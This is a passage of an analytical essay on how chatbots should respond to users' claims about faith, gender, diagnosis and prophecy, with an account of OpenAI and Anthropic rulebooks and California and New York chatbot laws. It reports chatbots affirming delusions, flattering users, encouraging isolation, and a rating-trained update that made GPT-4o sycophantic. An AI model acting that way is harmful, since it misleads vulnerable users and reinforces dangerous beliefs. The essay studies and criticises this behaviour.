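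### Chatbots as partners in forming beliefs

The usual objection to affirmation is that it turns into sycophancy. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) raises the deeper concern that a chatbot may help create the belief it affirms. Osler draws on theories of distributed cognition, which treat thinking as something people do partly with objects and with one another. In a famous philosophical example, Otto, a man with memory loss, relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum, so the notebook serves as part of his memory. A long-married couple can also remember an event together, each adding details and correcting the other.

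A chatbot stores and develops the user's thoughts as a notebook might, and responds as a companion would. The companion role matters because people use one another to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise asks her partner whether he hears it too. If she asks a chatbot instead, its answer may feel like confirmation even though it can't hear the room.

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a chatbot companion named Sarai that he was an assassin. He believed he was a Sith, a *Star Wars* villain, and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai said it was impressed. When he asked whether it still loved him knowing what he was, it replied, "Absolutely I do." He entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day with a loaded crossbow, and psychiatrists later judged that he was psychotic. His question to Sarai was partly a claim about his identity, and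 the reply accepted both him and that claim.

Psychiatrists have long observed that many people with delusions don't act on them. A patient may believe he is a general but never try to give orders. Osler suggests that Sarai's replies helped make Chail's private belief feel shared, and so helped him to act, but describes this as speculation. We can't tell from one case whether he would have acted without the chatbot.

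Osler also doubts that better safeguards will solve the problem. A chatbot has to build on the user's account because it has no other access to their life. In Osler's example, a user tells Claude that her mother is hiding an inheritance in a Swiss vault, and Claude takes the story as true and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. No fact-checking system could easily establish whether the vault exists. Friends also help to shape people's stories about themselves, but they have usually met the other people involved.

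The case for affirmation still stands, but it depends on how settled the user's identity is. Accepting a settled self-description leaves the user roughly where they were, whereas someone who is still working out who they are may adopt an identity partly because the chatbot supplied it. Osler sees benefits too, since a nonjudgemental listener may reduce shame and give lonely people room to explore. But they can explore only if the chatbot lets them change their minds.

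### The case for arguing

Supporters of engagement think that neutrality and affirmation both treat users as people who can't handle disagreement. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) write in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that a conversation with a chatbot can help someone grow morally and intellectually if its reasons convince them to change their moral view, but can prevent or even reverse that growth if they merely defer to it. A chatbot that gives its reasons and disagrees openly at least makes that growth possible. Zagzebski's point about understanding supports the same conclusion, because the man with the estranged brother needs to see why he should apologise.

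*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER, which challenges people with opposing moral perspectives. Its designers warn that users may treat the conversation as a contest to win if the AI never concedes a point, and that they get no real challenge if it concedes too readily. The AI may also draw its opposing views from a narrow range of moral traditions, so that users think they have faced the best objections when they have heard only the most familiar ones. Some users may also let the AI form their moral beliefs for them, which the prototype is meant to help them avoid.

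In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, people facing moral dilemmas accepted a chatbot's advice as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser. With conspiracy theories, by contrast, removing the evidence took away most of the AI's effect. People in a dilemma already see a case for each option, so any advice may be enough to sway them. An AI that explains its moral verdicts may therefore seem to respect people's reasoning while influencing them mainly through the verdict.

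Lower trust doesn't seem to reduce this influence much. In one of Landes and colleagues' studies, participants considered human advisers more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as well on everyday moral dilemmas.

Lack and colleagues worry that displayed reasoning encourages deference, so they recommend discouraging people from asking models for the reasons behind their outputs. They are concerned with reasons that purport to show how the model reached its answer, which differ from arguments about the world. If a chatbot says that a prophecy failed because the predicted date passed without incident, the user can check this without believing anything about the chatbot's inner workings. Engaging with a user's beliefs is easier to defend when the chatbot relies on arguments the user can check in this way.

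The remaining objection is that a chatbot that argues openly still influences a vast number of people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used two chatbots, one programmed with deontological principles, which put duties first, and the other with utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their consequences. According to the title, such programming can change people's moral views. Whoever chooses the principles for a popular chatbot could therefore influence the moral views of millions of people.

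Telling people that a chatbot aims to persuade them makes the persuasion more honest, but it didn't detectably weaken the effect in the conspiracy experiments. Openness therefore addresses the objection that chatbots manipulate people, but not the objection that they influence so many. Defenders of engagement have to answer the second objection by pointing to the quality of the arguments. It would be alarming if a million people adopted one company's view of abortion, but not if they abandoned a false belief because they had seen good evidence against it.

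### Four users

The three approaches conflict less once we divide a user's statement into parts, as with the woman's claim to have ADHD.

| Statement | The user is best placed to know | Others may be better placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my faith" | Whether they still believe, and what prayer now feels like | What a scripture says and how scholars and clergy interpret it |
| "I think I might be a woman" | How different names and ways of living feel, and whether to claim the category | What hormones do to the body |
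| "I'm autistic" | How noise, touch and conversation affect them | How they behaved as a small child, and whether their traits meet the diagnostic criteria |
| "I'm a prophet" | What they heard or felt, and what it meant to them | Whether their predictions came true, and whether they are ill |

A chatbot has no grounds to dispute that the first user has lost their faith, and it can accept this without saying whether God exists. But the user may have lost their faith because a chatbot agreed that a scripture contradicts itself. The chatbot should argue that point by explaining how believers reconcile the passages and how convincing critics find the explanation. Huang and colleagues report that the Reddit user whom ChatGPT had persuaded that Islam was contradictory also noticed how easily AI could reinforce strong theological claims without grounding them in any credible religious authority.

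The chatbot could also ask what the user has stopped believing. Zagzebski, who defends the authority of religious communities, says that church members can reject a particular teaching after careful reflection and still remain members. Someone who no longer accepts a church's teaching on contraception may not have lost their faith. The chatbot would obscure that possibility if it sympathetically replied "it makes sense that you've moved on" or immediately defended the church.

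Someone who is still exploring their gender hasn't yet made a claim for anyone to accept. Woollard argues that only the individual can claim a gender, and that other people can at most justifiably believe that a particular gender would make sense for them. A chatbot that told a user "you're a trans woman" would therefore override the user's authority over their own gender, which affirmation is meant to protect. It could instead help the user describe what they feel, mention that people with similar feelings reach different conclusions, and give accurate information about any medical treatment they ask about.

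If the user later says "I'm a woman", Woollard's view supports taking her at her word. People who reject that view may still agree that a chatbot that has seen only a few messages doesn't know enough to tell her she is wrong. If she asks what makes someone a woman, the question is philosophically and politically disputed, and the chatbot can explain the competing answers while remaining courteous to her.

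The self-diagnosed user differs because a claim to be autistic, in the medical sense, is about how a person developed. Saying it sincerely doesn't make it true, so the metaphysical authority that Woollard defends for gender doesn't apply. The user still has epistemic authority over part of the evidence. Nobody else knows how a crowded supermarket sounds to them, and a clinician who doesn't ask may reach the wrong conclusion.

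"You're clearly autistic" is a poor reply because it makes a diagnosis without the evidence for one, and "only a doctor can tell you that" is poor because it ignores what the user knows. A better reply would accept the experiences as described, explain which of them are also common in anxiety or ADHD, and say what an assessment could add. The user can benefit from the conversation without settling the diagnosis, since ear defenders, for example, make a supermarket quieter whether or not the wearer is autistic.

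Affirming a user who believes they are a prophet can be dangerous, as Chail's case and the escalating conversations with Claude suggest. Surveying what different religions say about prophecy would be little better, because an excited user could read it as permission to continue. Arguing about theology might not help either. The doctors who treated the 19-year-old whose chatbot was named Noah avoided arguing about whether the chatbot was right.

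The chatbot can accept that the experience was real and powerful to the user, while saying plainly that it can't confirm a message from God. If it confirmed one earlier, it can say that it had no basis for doing so. It can then ask how much the user has slept and what they plan to do, and encourage them to talk to someone who knows them, such as a doctor or a trusted priest or imam. If they plan to give away their savings or confront someone, it should disagree with the plan.

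Refusing to endorse the belief is worthwhile even if the user goes on holding it. Zagzebski writes that people "cannot get away with living the life of a coherent paranoid", because contact with the social world keeps forcing them to adjust. Refusing to endorse a user's delusion leaves in place this pressure to adjust, which a chatbot's agreement could relieve.

Dividing statements into parts doesn't settle every case. The user who has lost their faith may read both sides and then ask, "But what do *you* think?" Defenders of engagement would have the chatbot answer and give its reasons, because declining would be evasive, while defenders of neutrality would have it decline. On a question that divides experts, neutrality has the better case. A chatbot's verdict on God would add little evidence, and some users would adopt it without weighing the reasons. The chatbot can still challenge the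 user's thinking without telling them what to conclude, by giving the best objection to whatever they now believe.

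## What developers and lawmakers require

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. The company released the new version of GPT-4o over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the chatbot's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

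OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the model agree with users more. This fits Shapira and colleagues' later conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worst with such ratings. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and describes no test that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

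The model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. It also said that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

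Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to affirm users even without the update, so withdrawing it didn't make ChatGPT neutral. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and outside developers could still build on it after that.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rulebook already had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, uses the same update as an example of the gap between rules and behaviour. Published rules are therefore better evidence of a developer's aims than of how its chatbot behaves.

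### OpenAI's Model Spec

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. For example, a user who mentions she is Catholic has not asked for a Catholic answer about divorce, but she can get one by asking what the Church teaches.

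The word "explicitly" matters because the Spec's rules have different levels of authority. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) explained that only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, while hints such as a user's history can also override weaker "guidelines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults, whereas the model's style should adapt to each person's preferences. The model can therefore be more enthusiastic with a user who seems to like enthusiasm, but that shouldn't make it more likely to agree with them. Users may not notice the difference, since an enthusiastic reply to "I think I have ADHD" sounds like agreement.

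The new guidance on context creates a similar difficulty. Under this guidance, the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. If it remembers that a user is an atheist, it might reasonably skip explaining what atheism is, but it shouldn't give a weaker account of the arguments for God. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user profiles showed that models don't reliably make this distinction.

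In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec also criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. A model should instead consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked, and help them think about it. It should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. For the woman with the lost keys, this would mean mentioning poor sleep and explaining what an assessment involves, then leaving her to decide whether to book one.

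This is close to what defenders of engagement want, except that it doesn't require the model to argue for a conclusion. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. Identity claims that mix private experience with a diagnosis are among those cases.

In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. OpenAI says the model should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. A new section discouraged replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. ChatGPT's advice to the Danish student to keep his ideas from people who didn't understand him would have broken both rules. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which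 matters when a user treats a delusion as fact and asks only what to do next.

### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current style of rulebook for Claude, a "constitution" that relies more on describing a good character than on ranking instructions. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have, if anything, moved further apart, because OpenAI's latest revision removed or reduced passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity.

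The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on Claude in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude should have the courage to say things people may not want to hear, and should examine speculative ideas critically instead of offering empty validation. For contested political and moral questions, the constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Claude should explain the main views fairly and generally keep its own opinion to itself, but where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly.

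Like other defenses of neutrality, the constitution cites the number of people Claude talks to as a reason for this restraint. It also asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy, which is their ability to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning.

The constitution allows Claude to answer questions within a religious framework when the context makes that framework clear. Explaining what a teaching means to believers doesn't count as endorsing it. Anthropic was more specific about possible delusions in the instructions it published for its Claude app in 2025. It told Claude to avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis, to share its concerns openly, and to suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts.

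| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute about values | Answer objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a perspective | Present the main views fairly and usually withhold an opinion |
| A weak or speculative idea | Be truthful and don't say what the user seems to want to hear | Examine it critically and avoid empty validation |
| A question about religious teaching | Answer from a religious perspective on request | Explain the teaching from within the religion without endorsing it |
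| A choice the user may regret | Point out what the user may have missed, then let them decide | Be honest about concerns and respect the user's right to decide |
| A possible delusion | Acknowledge feelings without reinforcing the belief | Avoid reinforcing the belief and state concerns openly |

Both companies ask their models to stay neutral on disputed values, disagree with users who get facts wrong, and be considerate throughout. Deciding which kind of question a user has asked is the hard part. Suppose a man asks what it means in Islam to dream of the Prophet Muhammad. Claude can explain the traditional interpretations without endorsing any of them. But if he asked because he hasn't slept for four nights and believes he has been chosen, the same accurate answer may confirm his belief, and the guidance on delusions should take priority. Claude could know this only if he mentioned the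 sleepless nights or Claude asked.

The request for courage also conflicts with the request for restraint. A user who says her church has lied to her may be making a historical claim, which Claude should correct if it is wrong, or expressing a loss of faith, which Claude has no reason to dispute. She may feel that Claude is defending the church if it corrects the history, or take its silence as agreement if it says nothing.

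### How well the models follow the rules

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepts its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. On the day it published the new version, the company updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make replies shorter and reduce "overly flattering language", according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update went to people on the Free and Go plans and those who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that ChatGPT can switch to when they reach their GPT-6 message limit.

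The announcement includes no measurements of flattery before or after the update, so it doesn't show whether paying subscribers now have the more flattering chatbot. A chatbot that uses less flattering language may still agree with users just as often. If Sun and Wang's finding about compliments applies here, removing the praise but not the agreement could make the agreement more convincing.

Figures for particular subjects are more informative than an overall score. Anthropic's spring 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Users are also unlikely to discover that a chatbot was wrong to agree with them on these subjects. The figures aren't comparable with Sharma and colleagues'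 much lower rates of severe distortion, since a reply can be sycophantic without putting anyone at risk of a delusion.

OpenAI has published results on delusions, but for models it has since replaced. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke the company's safety guidelines by about 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. How many such replies remain depends on the original rate. If 10% of replies had broken the guidelines before the update, between 2% and 3.5% still would.

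The size of the improvement also depended on how OpenAI measured it. In automated tests on difficult conversations, including ones about psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the updated model. When clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesirable replies. These results don't conflict, because the comparisons used different older models, but the improvement clinicians found was much smaller.

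*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Such tests can catch a model that breaks a clear rule, as the April 2025 update did. They are less useful when two rules conflict, because the test writer must first decide which should take priority. They also have to use long conversations, because a single-question test can't detect a chatbot building on its own earlier endorsements.

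### California and New York

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what companies must tell users and how chatbots respond to talk of suicide. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts some products, such as bots that only handle customer service. As enacted, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to do the following:

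- **Tell users that the chatbot is AI**, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- **Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm**, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services, and publish its details.
- **Protect users they know to be minors** by telling them they are talking to AI, reminding them at least every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
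- **Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.**
- **Report every year from 1 July 2027** to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't prohibit a chatbot from endorsing false beliefs, and the annual reports won't show how often one confirmed a delusion.

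New York already had a law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025. It requires companies to tell users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that they aren't communicating with a human, and to repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Unlike California's general notice, this one is required whether or not anyone might be fooled. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

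New York's Senate Bill S9051, from the 2025–2026 session, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, according to the title of its amended version, S9051B. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it alongside SB 243 when discussing lawmakers' interest in warning labels. However, a ban on unsafe features would change the chatbot itself, while a label leaves the chatbot unchanged and relies on the user to resist it.

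In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if they could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using such products. The bill would also have required someone to decide when validation had displaced accuracy, which is feasible for a false claim about medicine but much harder for a teenager's statement about faith or gender.

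### What disclosure can do

Few people in the reported cases seem to have thought the chatbot was human, which is the mistake an AI notice corrects. Ms. A understood how language models work, and the Danish student knew that he had uploaded his diary to ChatGPT. SB 243 wouldn't require a notice for the woman with the lost keys if a reasonable person would realise she was using a chatbot. Some users trust a chatbot's agreement because they expect a machine to be impartial, so reminding them that it is a machine gives them no reason to doubt that agreement.

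The experiment on warning labels supports this objection, because a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on trust or beliefs. Its participants were adults, mostly aged 25 to 44, but the strictest duties in SB 243 protect minors. The conversations were also short, so the experiment can't show whether interrupting a long session helps.

These laws may help more by interrupting long conversations than by reminding people that they're talking to an AI. A reminder every three hours would have reached Allan Brooks about four times in a continuous 14-hour session with ChatGPT. Telling him to stop and sleep might have done more good than telling him ChatGPT wasn't human, but SB 243 requires break reminders only for known minors, and Brooks was an adult. Researchers could compare the two messages by randomly assigning them to people who already have very long conversations.

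Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the chatbot's replies instead of relying on labels. They suggest that the chatbot include several perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason through a situation before it validates their view. A law could require companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results by subject without prescribing what a chatbot must say about God or gender. Parents and regulators could then see whether a chatbot that rarely flatters users about their code often flatters them when they ask about a spiritual calling.
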